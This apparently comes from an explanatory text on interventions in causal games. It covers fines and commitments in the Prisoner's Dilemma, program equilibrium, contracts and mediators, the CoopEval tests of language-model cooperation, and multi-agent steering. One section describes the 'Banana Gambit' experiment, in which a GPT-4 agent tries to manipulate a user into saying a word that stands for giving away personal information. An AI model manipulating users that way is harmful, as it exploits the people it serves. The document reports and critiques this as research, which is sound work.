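In the causal game, announcing a fine f for defection before the prisoners choose their policies is a pre-policy intervention on the tables of both utility variables. If the authorities impose the fine after the prisoners have chosen, both still defect, and each gets −2 − f instead of −2.

A moderate fine can do the same even when everyone knows about it. With f = 2, prisoners who keep expecting each other to defect get −4 each, twice the loss they had without a fine. The third equilibrium shifts opposite to the intended direction, as the mixed one did in the household game. Raising the fine from 1.5 to 2.5 lowers the probability of cooperation from 3/4 to 1/4. If the prisoners adjust from their current strategies, the authorities could raise the fine above 3 until both cooperate, then reduce it to 1.5, and both would keep cooperating.

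To make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, the fine has to apply to both prisoners. If only Alice faces it, Bob still defects whatever she does, and a fine above 3 just makes her cooperate while he defects. The fine also has to apply to the act of defecting. A penalty for mutual defection alone isn't enough, because defecting against a cooperator still yields 0 instead of −1.

A reward for each act of cooperation has the same thresholds as the fine, but someone has to pay the reward every time it works, while a large enough fine is never collected because nobody defects. A bonus for *mutual* cooperation is weaker because mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large the bonus is. The reward that Mishra and colleagues show only to Alice is a mutual-cooperation bonus of exactly 1, and their total of −4.5 assumes that she responds by cooperating half the time.

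### Copying what Bob does

Bob will cooperate without any change to his payoffs if Alice sees his move before making hers and a public commitment binds her to copy it. He then gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Letting Alice see Bob's move adds an arrow from his decision to hers, and the commitment fixes her decision rule.

Both steps are necessary. If Alice sees Bob's move but remains free to choose her rule, she defects whatever he does, so Bob, expecting this, defects too. Bob must also know of her commitment. If he doesn't, he defects, she copies him, and both get −2 as before. A secret commitment to copy therefore does not lower Alice's payoff, unlike a secret commitment to cooperate.

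Bob still cooperates if Alice misreads his move with a probability e below 1/6. His expected payoff is −1 − 4e from cooperating and −2 + 2e from defecting.

Alice can do better than copying Bob. Suppose she commits to defect if he defects, and to cooperate with probability a if he cooperates. Cooperating then gives Bob −5 + 4a, which is at least the −2 he gets from defecting when a is at least 3/4. At a = 3/4 he is indifferent, and if he cooperates, Alice gets −3/4 instead of −1. The best commitments in the Stackelberg games produced the same kind of tie, which Alice can avoid here by setting a slightly above 3/4.

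### Copying Bob's decision rule

Now suppose Alice can't see Bob's move, but her decision rule depends on his decision rule, perhaps because she has a copy of his instructions. In Mishra and colleagues' terms, this is a soft intervention on a mechanism variable. It replaces Alice's best-response relation with one that sets her probability of cooperating equal to Bob's, while Bob keeps his best-response relation.

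Only mutual defection is consistent with both relations. Bob's relation compares his possible rules while holding Alice's rule at its current value, and defection is his best response to every value. Alice's relation then holds only if she defects too. If both cooperated, Alice's relation would hold but Bob's would not, because he would expect to get 0 by defecting while Alice kept cooperating.

When Alice copied Bob's *action*, her fixed rule specified what she would do after each of his moves, so Bob's best response to that rule took her reaction into account. If she copies his *rule* instead, her rule changes whenever his does, but a best response ignores this because it holds her rule fixed.

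To cooperate, Bob must foresee that changing his rule would change hers. He would then choose his probability of cooperating, c, knowing that hers would also be c. If they randomise independently, his expected payoff is

−c² − 5c(1 − c) − 2(1 − c)² = 2c² − c − 2

This is −2 at c = 0 and reaches its maximum of −1 at c = 1, so he cooperates. An analyst can represent this foresight by also replacing Bob's rationality relation, or by making the choice of a rule an earlier decision that Alice's rule responds to.

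Foresight may not help a learning program that improves its rule in small steps. As c rises from 0, Bob's payoff first falls, to −2.125 at c = 1/4, and exceeds −2 only when c is above 1/2. A program that accepted only small changes that raised its payoff would stay at mutual defection.

If Alice and Bob each commit to copying the other's probability of cooperating, any probability is consistent as long as they share it. Because the commitments are circular, they don't determine what either prisoner does.

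### Program equilibrium and the commitment folk theorem

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program and then acts for its owner. Suppose Alice submits the program "If the other program has the same text as this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." If Bob submits the same text, both programs cooperate and he gets −1. If he submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most −2. The same holds for Alice, so the two identical programs are in equilibrium.

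Choosing a program is an ordinary decision in this larger game. Bob can treat Alice's program as fixed, as Nash equilibrium requires, and still take her reaction into account, because her program specifies it. Comparing the programs' texts also avoids the circularity that arises when each program must determine what the other will do before it acts. But a program that behaves identically fails the comparison if its text has one extra space. A pair of programs that always defect is also an equilibrium.

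A folk theorem shows that a game allows a wide range of equilibrium payoffs. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Lehrer and Samet prove one for two-player games in which each player can make a commitment that depends on the other's commitment. Their setup rules out circular commitments and lets each player decline to commit. Any achievable pair of average payoffs is then an equilibrium outcome if it gives each player at least as much as that player can guarantee alone.

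Alice and Bob can each guarantee a payoff of −2 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers payoffs of −1 each, −2 each, and −3/4 for Alice with −2 for Bob, which is the division Alice would choose as leader. Conditional commitments make cooperation possible, but the theory does not determine which of these outcomes will occur.

### Promises that the players make themselves

In 1994 the economist Hal Varian proposed letting the players set their own incentives. Before play, each commits to paying the other a set amount for cooperating, and both see these promises before they act. If Bob promises h, Alice's gain from cooperating is h − 1 if he cooperates and h − 3 if he defects. The thresholds are again 1 and 3, but here the players pay each other.

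Compensation for breaking an agreement has the same thresholds. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* describes an evolutionary model in which one player proposes an agreement and pays a cost to set it up if the other accepts. Anyone who then defects against a cooperator owes compensation. If Alice and Bob make such an agreement, compensation above 1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, and compensation above 3 makes it the only one. Cooperation gives each of them 1 more than mutual defection, so a proposer who bears the whole set-up cost gains only if that cost is below 1. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) finds substantial cooperation in a similar model when the cost of arranging the agreement lies within certain limits.

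Players might not choose to make sufficient promises. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) gives conditions under which promises lead to cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where the players respond optimally to every pair of promises, including those nobody makes. For Alice and Bob, both promises must lie between 1 and 3 and differ by at most 1. Alice can't safely save money by promising less than Bob expects, because he may respond by defecting.

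But Alice and Bob may also both promise nothing and defect. To get Bob to cooperate on her own, Alice would have to promise him more than 3, but his cooperation is worth only 2 to her if she defects.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) found that promises that can depend on what both players do don't always lead to efficient outcomes. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) overstates this result, claiming that side payments to which players commit unilaterally will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can with the payoffs used here.

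Suppose Alice promises to pay Bob 2 if she defects while he cooperates, and Bob makes the same promise to her. A lone defector then gets −2, which is less than the −1 each gets from mutual cooperation, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Alice also can't gain by making a different promise. If she then cooperates with any positive probability, her expected payoff is at most −1. If she always defects, Bob can secure −2 by defecting too, and since their combined payoff is then at most −4, she gets at most −2.

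The limit applies when the temptation to defect is larger, for example when informing on a silent partner is worth 2.5 instead of 0. Mutual silence still gives the highest total, but Alice can now promise to pay Bob 3.1 if he stays silent while she informs. Bob then gets −1.9, which he prefers to the −2 he would get by informing too, and Alice gets −0.6. Bob can't prevent this with promises of his own, because Alice can also promise to return whatever he pays her. No matter how they divide the payoff from mutual silence, at least one of them gets −1 or less and would gain by switching to such a promise.

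Varian's simpler promises still work in this second game. They can't depend on what the payer does, so Alice can't promise to pay for Bob's silence only when she informs. Under Charness and colleagues' conditions, promises of 3.5 each support mutual cooperation. Allowing the players more kinds of contract can therefore eliminate the cooperative equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to let a contract take effect only if the players accept it.

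### Experiments with people

Each experiment below has a clear counterpart in a causal graph, though none starts from one. In the experiments on Varian's promises, the players set part of the payoff tables themselves, and both see the change before they act.

*Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Andreoni and Varian, 1999) reports the first of these experiments. In its game, promises of 4 by one player and 3 by the other leave both indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and one unit more from each makes cooperation dominant. Charness and colleagues report that 26% of choices were cooperative without promises and 50.5% with them. The second figure includes rounds in which the promises were too small to make cooperation dominant, so it doesn't show that half of the players rejected a dominant action. Andreoni and Varian also saw signs that tastes for cooperation and fairness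 influenced the results.

Charness and colleagues chose games in which sufficient promises usually leave both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as equilibria, like a fine between 1 and 3. The payoffs in their first game, in US cents, were:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | (40, 52) | (8, 60) |
| Player 1 defects | (52, 8) | (28, 24) |

Here player 1 needs a promise of at least 12 to cooperate when player 2 does, and more than 20 to cooperate whatever player 2 does. For player 2, the thresholds are 8 and 16.

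The experiment had nine sessions of 16 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. For each of three games, two sessions allowed promises and a third served as the control. Everyone played 25 rounds with changing partners. The computer drew those partners from groups of four that never mixed, so each session gave four independent observations.

| Share of cooperative choices | Without promises | With promises |
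|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the controls make explanations other than the promises unlikely. However, the participants were not typical, because Charness and colleagues wanted to observe promises of the size that the theory requires and so recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science.

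About 68% of promise pairs made mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the game that followed. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points more common when the promises were only just sufficient than when they were too small. It rose by another 18 to 38 points when the promises gave each player a strict reason to match the other's cooperation.

Even promises that fit a cooperative equilibrium often failed to produce mutual cooperation. In the first two games, a subtle argument rules out mutual defection after such promises, yet both players cooperated in only 54% and 60% of these cases. In the third game, mutual defection is consistent with the theory after most of the promises people made, and both players cooperated in 29% of cases.

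Cooperation was most common when players made equal promises. In the first game, both players cooperated in 77% of the pairs that made equal and sufficient promises, compared with 40% of the pairs whose promises widened the gap between their payoffs. The theory does not explain this difference. The promises may not have caused it, because players chose their own promises, and those who chose equal ones may have been more cooperative to begin with.

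Bracht (2010) tested a similar offer in a trust game, where an investor decides whether to trust an allocator with money. The allocator could first offer to pay the investor to cooperate. Participants reached the efficient outcome two-thirds of the time when it was possible, but Bracht also found that the payment partly displaced their other motives for cooperating.

*Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma* (Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa, 2017) instead gives each player a veto after play. Each player approves or rejects the other's choice, and a single rejection gives both the payoffs of mutual defection. Both know this rule from the start, but neither commits to using the veto in a particular way. If Bob defects while Alice cooperates, she rejects his choice because −2 is better for her than −5. Bob therefore gets at most −2 by defecting, but gets −1 by cooperating if Alice also cooperates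 and both approve.

Players should cooperate in theory if they discard weakly dominated actions, starting from the last stage. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Subgame-perfect equilibrium also allows mutual defection, because a player who expects the other to defect gets −2 either way. In laboratory tests, the veto led to significantly more cooperation than Varian's promises.

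Cooperation between the players can harm other people. If the two firms in the earlier market each produced 30 instead of 40, each would earn 1800 instead of 1600, and the price would rise from 40 to 60. Each would be tempted to produce more, but binding promises could remove that temptation. Charness and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should take care to keep such side contracts between competitors illegal.

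### Contracts between learning programs

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) use formal contracts to change the rewards in games between reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them rewards. The main theorem concerns Markov games, in which the situation changes from step to step depending on the agents' actions. If all agents can observe the situation and the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal, which is a stronger result than the existence of one optimal equilibrium.

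A simple version with Alice and Bob shows how a contract can rule out mutual defection. Alice proposes a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 10, and Bob pays her 0.9 for signing. Bob can only accept or reject it. If he rejects it, both defect and he gets −2. If he accepts, both cooperate and he gets −1.9, so he accepts, and Alice gets −0.1.

Alice has a strong incentive to propose a contract that maximises the total payoff, because she keeps nearly all of the gain. The main drawback is this unequal split. Tewolde and colleagues note that variants of contracting that exclude inefficient outcomes can divide the benefits very unequally.

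The theorem describes equilibria, but agents that learn by trial and error may not reach them. Christoffersen and colleagues found practical difficulties when they trained deep-learning agents to use contracts in several social dilemmas. They developed a training method, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, and report that it leads to high total payoffs.

### Contracts and mediators for language models

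*CoopEval* compares several ways to get language models to cooperate when they are instructed to maximise their own points. The experiment used six model configurations, all from 2025 or earlier: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues matched them in every combination, three times each, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game and two other dilemmas.

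In the contract condition, each model proposed payments that depended on the players' actions. The players voted on the proposals, then decided whether to accept the winning proposal before they acted. The contract is a public change to the payoff tables.

In the mediator condition, they proposed and voted on a mediator, a third party to which each player can delegate its decision. The players know the mediator's entire plan in advance, and the mediator sees who has delegated. For Alice and Bob, a good plan is to cooperate for both if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If Alice delegates, Bob gets −1 by delegating and at most −2 otherwise. The mediator serves the same purpose as comparing program texts, but neither player has to read the other's instructions.

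Two further conditions relied on records of past behaviour. In one, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the other, partners changed every round and each model received its new partner's history. These conditions don't need a fixed public contract or plan, because players can punish defection later.

The results below are averaged over the four games and scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs become more common over 1,000 steps.

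| | All models equally common | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With changing partners, the average was 0.32 when the models were shown only their current partner's past interactions, and 0.23 when they were also shown those of that partner's earlier partners.

Without a mechanism, nearly all the models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games. The large gains under contracts and mediators are good evidence that these models respond to announced changes in their incentives. But the models also proposed and voted on solutions, which they didn't do in the unmodified games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the payments or the mediator's plan. A control in which the models voted on a contract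 that was not enforced would separate the effect of the payments from that of proposing and voting.

The last column is weaker evidence because no model learned or changed its behaviour during the selection. The simulation recalculated averages from the payoffs already measured, giving more weight to the models that did well. It shows that the mechanisms rewarded cooperative models in this set, but a new model trained to exploit contracts might behave differently.

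The Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval* is also an easy case for contracts. A player gains 1 by defecting, whether the other cooperates or defects, so any penalty above 1 makes cooperation dominant. For Alice and Bob, by contrast, a penalty between 1 and 3 leads to cooperation only if the players also expect each other to cooperate. About 81% of the contracts proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperation at least weakly dominant.

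Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support mutual cooperation in equilibrium, provided that play is likely enough to continue in the two that rely on past behaviour. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. With contracts, for example, a player who expects the other to reject the agreement gains nothing by accepting it.

Individual models also fared very differently. Under contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts can transfer points between players. Claude averaged 0.56, with a wide margin of error, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator but accepted winning contracts more reliably. This difference explains much of contracts' advantage over mediators when all the models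 were equally common.

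## Finding an intervention and estimating its effect

An analyst can work out the best intervention by hand in a game as small as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but needs a program to search for it in larger games. In real markets the payoffs are often unknown as well, so the analyst has to estimate the effect of an intervention from data.

### Searching for a rule to fix

Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm that searches for the best decision rule to fix. It keeps a probability distribution over possible rules, described by adjustable numbers θ, and repeats three steps:

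1. Draw a rule from the distribution.
2. Let the other agents respond to the rule, and estimate the probability of the desired outcome y.
3. Change θ slightly in the direction that raises this probability.

The probability in step 2 is

P(y | do(rule)) = Σ P(y | π) × P(π | do(rule))

where π runs over the policy profiles that contain the fixed rule. Their definition of a pre-policy's causal effect left open how likely each equilibrium is. In the algorithm, the other agents' learning settles this, because only the equilibria they actually reach enter the sum. A different learning method could lead them elsewhere and make a different rule look best.

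The household game shows why the algorithm draws rules from a distribution. Suppose the robot helps with probability p. The human takes out the rubbish if 2p is greater than 1, so the two work together with probability p if p is above 1/2 and never if it is below. A search that started at p = 0.3 and adjusted p directly would get stuck, because small changes to p have no effect there.

Suppose the algorithm draws p uniformly from the range θ − 0.3 to θ + 0.3. At θ = 0.3, one draw in six is above 1/2, and the average probability of working together is about 0.09. Raising θ by 0.01 raises that average by about 0.01, so the search moves in the right direction. If the range were only θ − 0.1 to θ + 0.1, no draw would be above 1/2 and the search would still be stuck.

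A game this small can be solved at once with a linear program like the ones for optimal commitment, which maximises p subject to 2p ≥ 1. Gradient search is meant for games that are too large for a linear program but can still be simulated. Step 2 takes the most computation, since the other agents must learn a response to every rule drawn. Liu and colleagues list scalability and the need for already trained policies as limitations.

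### Tests in a gridworld and in dialogues

The three experiments include no results for the gradient search itself. The first is an illustration without numerical results. A blue agent, standing in for a human, wants to reach a green square in as few steps as possible, and two other agents act as movable barriers. When one barrier blocks the way to the bottom-right corner, the blue agent goes to the top-right corner instead.

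This outcome is an equilibrium only because the barriers always get a payoff of zero. Any position is a best response for them, so any placement is an equilibrium when the blue agent takes its shortest remaining path.

In the second experiment, two copies of GPT-4 bargain over an object in NegotiationArena, a benchmark for language models. The object costs the seller 40 ZUP, the benchmark's currency. Without intervention, the two agree on an average price of about 46 ZUP. The intervention makes the buyer name a fixed price and ignore all counter-offers. The search for this price starts at 50 ZUP. After each deal, a language model reads the exchange and recommends raising or lowering the price by 1 or 3 ZUP. After five rounds, the price averaged over five runs is close to 40 ZUP.

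The search had little to discover because its instructions included the usual price of 46 and the task of finding how low the price could go. A buyer who insists on 41 from the start would be a useful baseline, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

They argue that the agreed price is a Nash equilibrium because neither side could do better by changing it alone. This is plausible after the intervention, since a seller who faces a truly final offer above 40 should accept it. But the same argument would apply to any price between the seller's cost and the object's value to the buyer. They did not test whether the seller could have got more by holding out.

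The third experiment is the "Banana Gambit". One copy of GPT-4, the Gambit, answers a user's questions but tries to make the user say "banana", which stands for giving away personal information. The intervention is an opening message which suggests that the word will come later if the Gambit answers properly first. A person wrote one such message. A language model produced another by revising its drafts in response to comments from an evaluator. GPT-4 then graded how informative the answers were, from 1 to 10:

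| Topic | No message | Message by a person | Learned message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Cooking | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Fitness | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Pet care | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Average | 4.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

(The paper gives 7.42 as the average for the message by a person, but the four scores average 7.68.)

The learned message did slightly worse than the handwritten one. Nearly all of its advantage over no message comes from science and fitness, where the Gambit got the lowest possible score without a message. The published margins of error come from grading each answer ten times, so they reflect the grader's consistency, not variation between conversations. The scores also don't measure whether the user avoided saying the word, which was the original purpose.

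The Gambit and the user probably don't reach an equilibrium, because a user who already has a good answer no longer has a reason to say "banana". A formal pre-policy would bind the user to the promise, but the Gambit receives only a message that nobody enforces. If it reasoned as the theory assumes, it would ignore the message. The experiment shows that a message can change what GPT-4 does, but not that the theory predicts the change.

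### Steering one member of a team

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* comes from an overlapping group of researchers and has a more practical design. It doesn't fix the target agent's rule. It gives the target an extra reward and an extra input, then lets all the agents learn together. Every agent receives the team's reward for the task, and only the target is also rewarded for an additional goal:

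target's utility = task reward + additional reward

each other agent's utility = task reward

A small neural network, the pre-policy module, turns the target's observations and latest additional reward into a signal that helps the target choose an action. The other agents find out about the intervention only by learning from many rounds with a teammate that behaves differently.

The paper illustrates the idea with two logistics companies that share a warehouse. Each can have its robots save space or move quickly:

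| | B saves space | B moves quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | (9, 9) | (3, 6) |
| A moves quickly | (6, 3) | (5, 5) |

Both companies saving space is an equilibrium, and so is both moving quickly. If A alone receives a bonus of more than 2 for saving space, it saves space whatever B does. B then prefers to save space too, because this gives it 9 rather than 6. One bonus is enough because B wants to match A. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a fine that applied only to Alice left Bob defecting. The paper avoids such conflicts by giving the agents a shared task and requiring the additional goal to be compatible with it.

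The graph analysis concerns what the paper calls solvability. If two decision rules are relevant to each other, agents that learn separately can't settle their rules one at a time, and each agent's learning disturbs the other's. The usual remedy is to train the agents jointly. The paper argues that steering one agent also works, because it removes the loop from the relevance graph.

That is true if the intervention fixes the target's rule. A bonus alone doesn't remove the loop. Each company's payoff still depends on what the other does, so Koller and Milch's test still gives an arrow in each direction. A large bonus can make A's best action independent of B's, but that depends on the payoff values, not the graph. The paper also notes that the method best suited to its graph would update the target first and the other agents afterwards, and leaves this for future work.

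In the first set of experiments, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding, and the target's additional goal is to reach a particular landmark. The second set uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own and can give only a few hints. The additional goal in Hanabi is to follow a convention, such as hinting at a partner's fives before the partner discards them by mistake.

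With one agent steered, agents that learned separately did about as well on the landmark task as agents trained jointly by a standard method, and as well or better in Hanabi. Without the module, and with only the additional reward, the target still pursued its additional goal, but the team did notably worse at the task. Steering every agent gave similar task results to steering one, but weaker pursuit of the additional goal. In four-player Hanabi, steering one agent gave significantly higher scores than steering all or none.

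These results come from five random seeds per condition. Unsteered teams often did about as well as steered ones when the unsteered agents shared a single network. The steered teams' advantage in one version of Hanabi also disappeared when noise affected the agents' observations only during testing. The paper reports better task results for its method than for LIIR and LAIES, two methods that reward all agents, but neither of those was given a convention taken from human players.

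The effect also depends on which agent is steered. In a team with one fast agent and two of normal speed, steering a normal-speed agent worked somewhat better than steering the fast one. The researchers chose the targets by hand, and the method assumes that one already knows the game's structure.

The scoring rule makes it uncertain whether the agents in Hanabi reached the preferred equilibrium, though the paper treats their high additional reward as strong evidence that they did. For the convention about fives, the target loses a point if it gives some other hint while its partner holds an unhinted five. It loses nothing if it plays or discards a card instead, so it can get a perfect score without ever giving the hint about the five. A direct test would be to freeze all the agents except one, retrain that one, and check whether it can do better.

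### What data from one equilibrium leave open

In a simulation, researchers can change a rule and retrain the agents as often as they like, but an analyst of a real market may have only records of past behaviour, often from a single equilibrium.

Suppose that the two firms in the quantity game have always produced 40 each, at a price of 40. How much would firm 2 produce if someone publicly fixed firm 1's output at 60? At least three accounts fit the records equally well:

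| Account of the market | Firm 2's output after the announcement |
|---|---|
| The price is 120 minus total output, and production is free | 30 |
| The price is 80 minus half of total output, and producing q units costs q²/4 | 33⅓ |
| Firm 2 produces 40 out of habit | 40 |

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because firm 1's plan would be the same throughout. Secretly changing firm 1's output would show how the price depends on total output, but not how firm 2 reacts to an announcement, since firm 2 wouldn't know about the changes.

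One way to close the gap is to learn the payoffs and assume that agents play an equilibrium. Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term causal effects via behavioral game theory*, describe an example in which Athey, Levin and Seira used the bids in one timber auction format to infer what the timber was worth to each bidder, then calculated what each would bid in another format. This requires the observed bids to be in equilibrium already and these values to stay the same when the format changes.

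They contrast this with work by Bottou and co-workers on Bing's ad-scoring algorithm, which fitted a causal graph of queries, bids and prices to past data and assumed the graph would remain stable after a change. If advertisers revise how they bid, such a calculation gives the post-policy answer, the error that Lucas criticised.

### Short experiments and long-run effects

Short experiments can also mislead. In the two-firm market with gradual adjustment, a one-month trial of holding firm 1's output at 60 would show the firm losing 400, although the eventual effect is a gain of 200.

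Online platforms usually test a new rule by applying it to a random half of their users for a limited time. Toulis and Parkes point out that the platform then doesn't observe two things it wants to know: how outcomes with everyone under the new rule compare with outcomes with everyone under the old one, and what happens after people have adapted.

They fill both gaps with a model of behaviour. Each agent follows one of a fixed number of behaviours, such as choosing at random or responding to opponents who choose at random. One part of the model predicts actions from a behaviour and the payoffs, and another predicts how the mix of behaviours changes over time. Their algorithm draws parameters for the model and simulates the whole population under each rule. It then averages the results, giving more weight to parameters that fit the observed actions.

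The method also assumes that the initial mix of behaviours does not depend on who gets the new rule, and that how the mix then changes depends only on the payoffs and past behaviour. The first assumption fails if people hear of a change in advance and start preparing for it. Announcements of the kind studied in causal games could easily cause this.

Toulis and Parkes tested the method on a 1992 experiment by Rapoport and Boebel, in which forty people each played one of two versions of a zero-sum game with five actions. The versions differed in the payments for winning and losing. Each person played four periods of 60 rounds. Toulis and Parkes hid the last period and tried to predict the difference between the two versions in it from the first three. They created a quantity to predict by imagining that players paid a fee for each action, and they drew 25 sets of fees at random.

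| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Behavioural model | 0.045 |
| Difference in the latest observed period | 0.185 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.361 |

Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time. For one example set of fees, the true effect was a gain of 5.4 cents, but the two simpler methods estimated losses of 5.1 and 16.4 cents.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. All 25 comparisons use the same forty people, so they are not independent tests. The hidden period also has the same split between the two versions as the earlier periods, so the test checks predictions over time but not what would happen if everyone played the same version.

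### Changing a mechanism and watching who adapts

The most direct approach is to change a mechanism and see which decision rules respond. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such experiments to identify which parts of a system are agents. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the mouse the cheese with probability

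0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this switches to going left. If the ice also changes so that the mouse usually slips, going right is best again. A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't adapt in this way. It would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

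The experimenter cannot tell a mouse about a change, so the experiment relies on repeated trials. For a pre-policy intervention, the experimenter changes the position of the cheese in every trial, waits until the mouse has stopped learning, and then observes its behaviour. For a post-policy intervention, the experimenter makes the change in a single trial after the mouse has stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, such experiments can recover the mechanised graph, from which one can identify the decision and utility variables.

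Whether something counts as an agent depends on how much of its history one includes. A thermostat doesn't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process of a reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which is frozen. Finding out how such a system would respond to an announced change therefore requires retraining it under that change. Testing the frozen policy shows only the post-policy effect.

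The dialogue experiments are a borderline case. Reading the opening message didn't change GPT-4's weights, so one could treat the message as a new observation given to the same decision rule. One could also treat it as determining the rule GPT-4 uses for the rest of the conversation. The two descriptions lead to different causal games.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a related criticism of the algorithm for finding agents. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example when the modeller labels some variables as mechanisms, but not in essentially the same model without the labels. It also assumes that some variables represent utilities, and it gives a yes-or-no answer where a degree might fit better. The paper proposes a continuous measure of goal-directedness for ordinary causal models.

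Experiments on mechanisms are also harder when a game has several equilibria. For example, an experimenter who sets a fine of 1.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma could observe either mutual defection or mutual cooperation, depending on which fines the players faced before. To predict the effect of a new fine, the experimenter also has to know which equilibrium the players are in now.

### Computing time and software

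Even with known payoffs, the number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of observations. A decision with two actions and k yes-or-no observations has 2^(2^k) deterministic rules, which is 4 for one observation, 256 for three and more than four billion for five.

The relevance graph can reduce the work. A game with ten decisions and four possible rules for each has more than a million combinations of rules. If the graph has no loops, one can solve the decisions in sequence and compare only 40 rules in total. If it has loops, one has to solve the decisions in each loop together.

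Learning methods avoid listing the rules, but training takes computing time. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a run took about five minutes for the landmark task and about an hour for Hanabi on high-end graphics processors. At that speed, trying 100 candidate rules in Hanabi and retraining the other agents for each would take about 100 hours. Training the target and the other agents together avoids this repeated retraining, but the others may not be playing a best response when training stops.

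PyCID, an open-source Python library by Hammond and colleagues, is suitable for small games. The user lists the arrows of the graph, says which decision and utility variables belong to which agent, and supplies the probability tables. It can also draw the graph and analyse incentives in games with one agent. It accepts diagrams whose arrows aren't causal, but its intervention functions aren't valid for them.

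Hammond and colleagues (2021) show how the library finds every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which no player randomises. For other tasks, the library can pass a game to Gambit, an older program for computing equilibria.

Searching only for equilibria without randomisation affects the answers to intervention queries. In the job-market game, such a search would miss the family of equilibria in which half of the hard workers study. In the insurance market after the ban on different prices, it would find no equilibrium.
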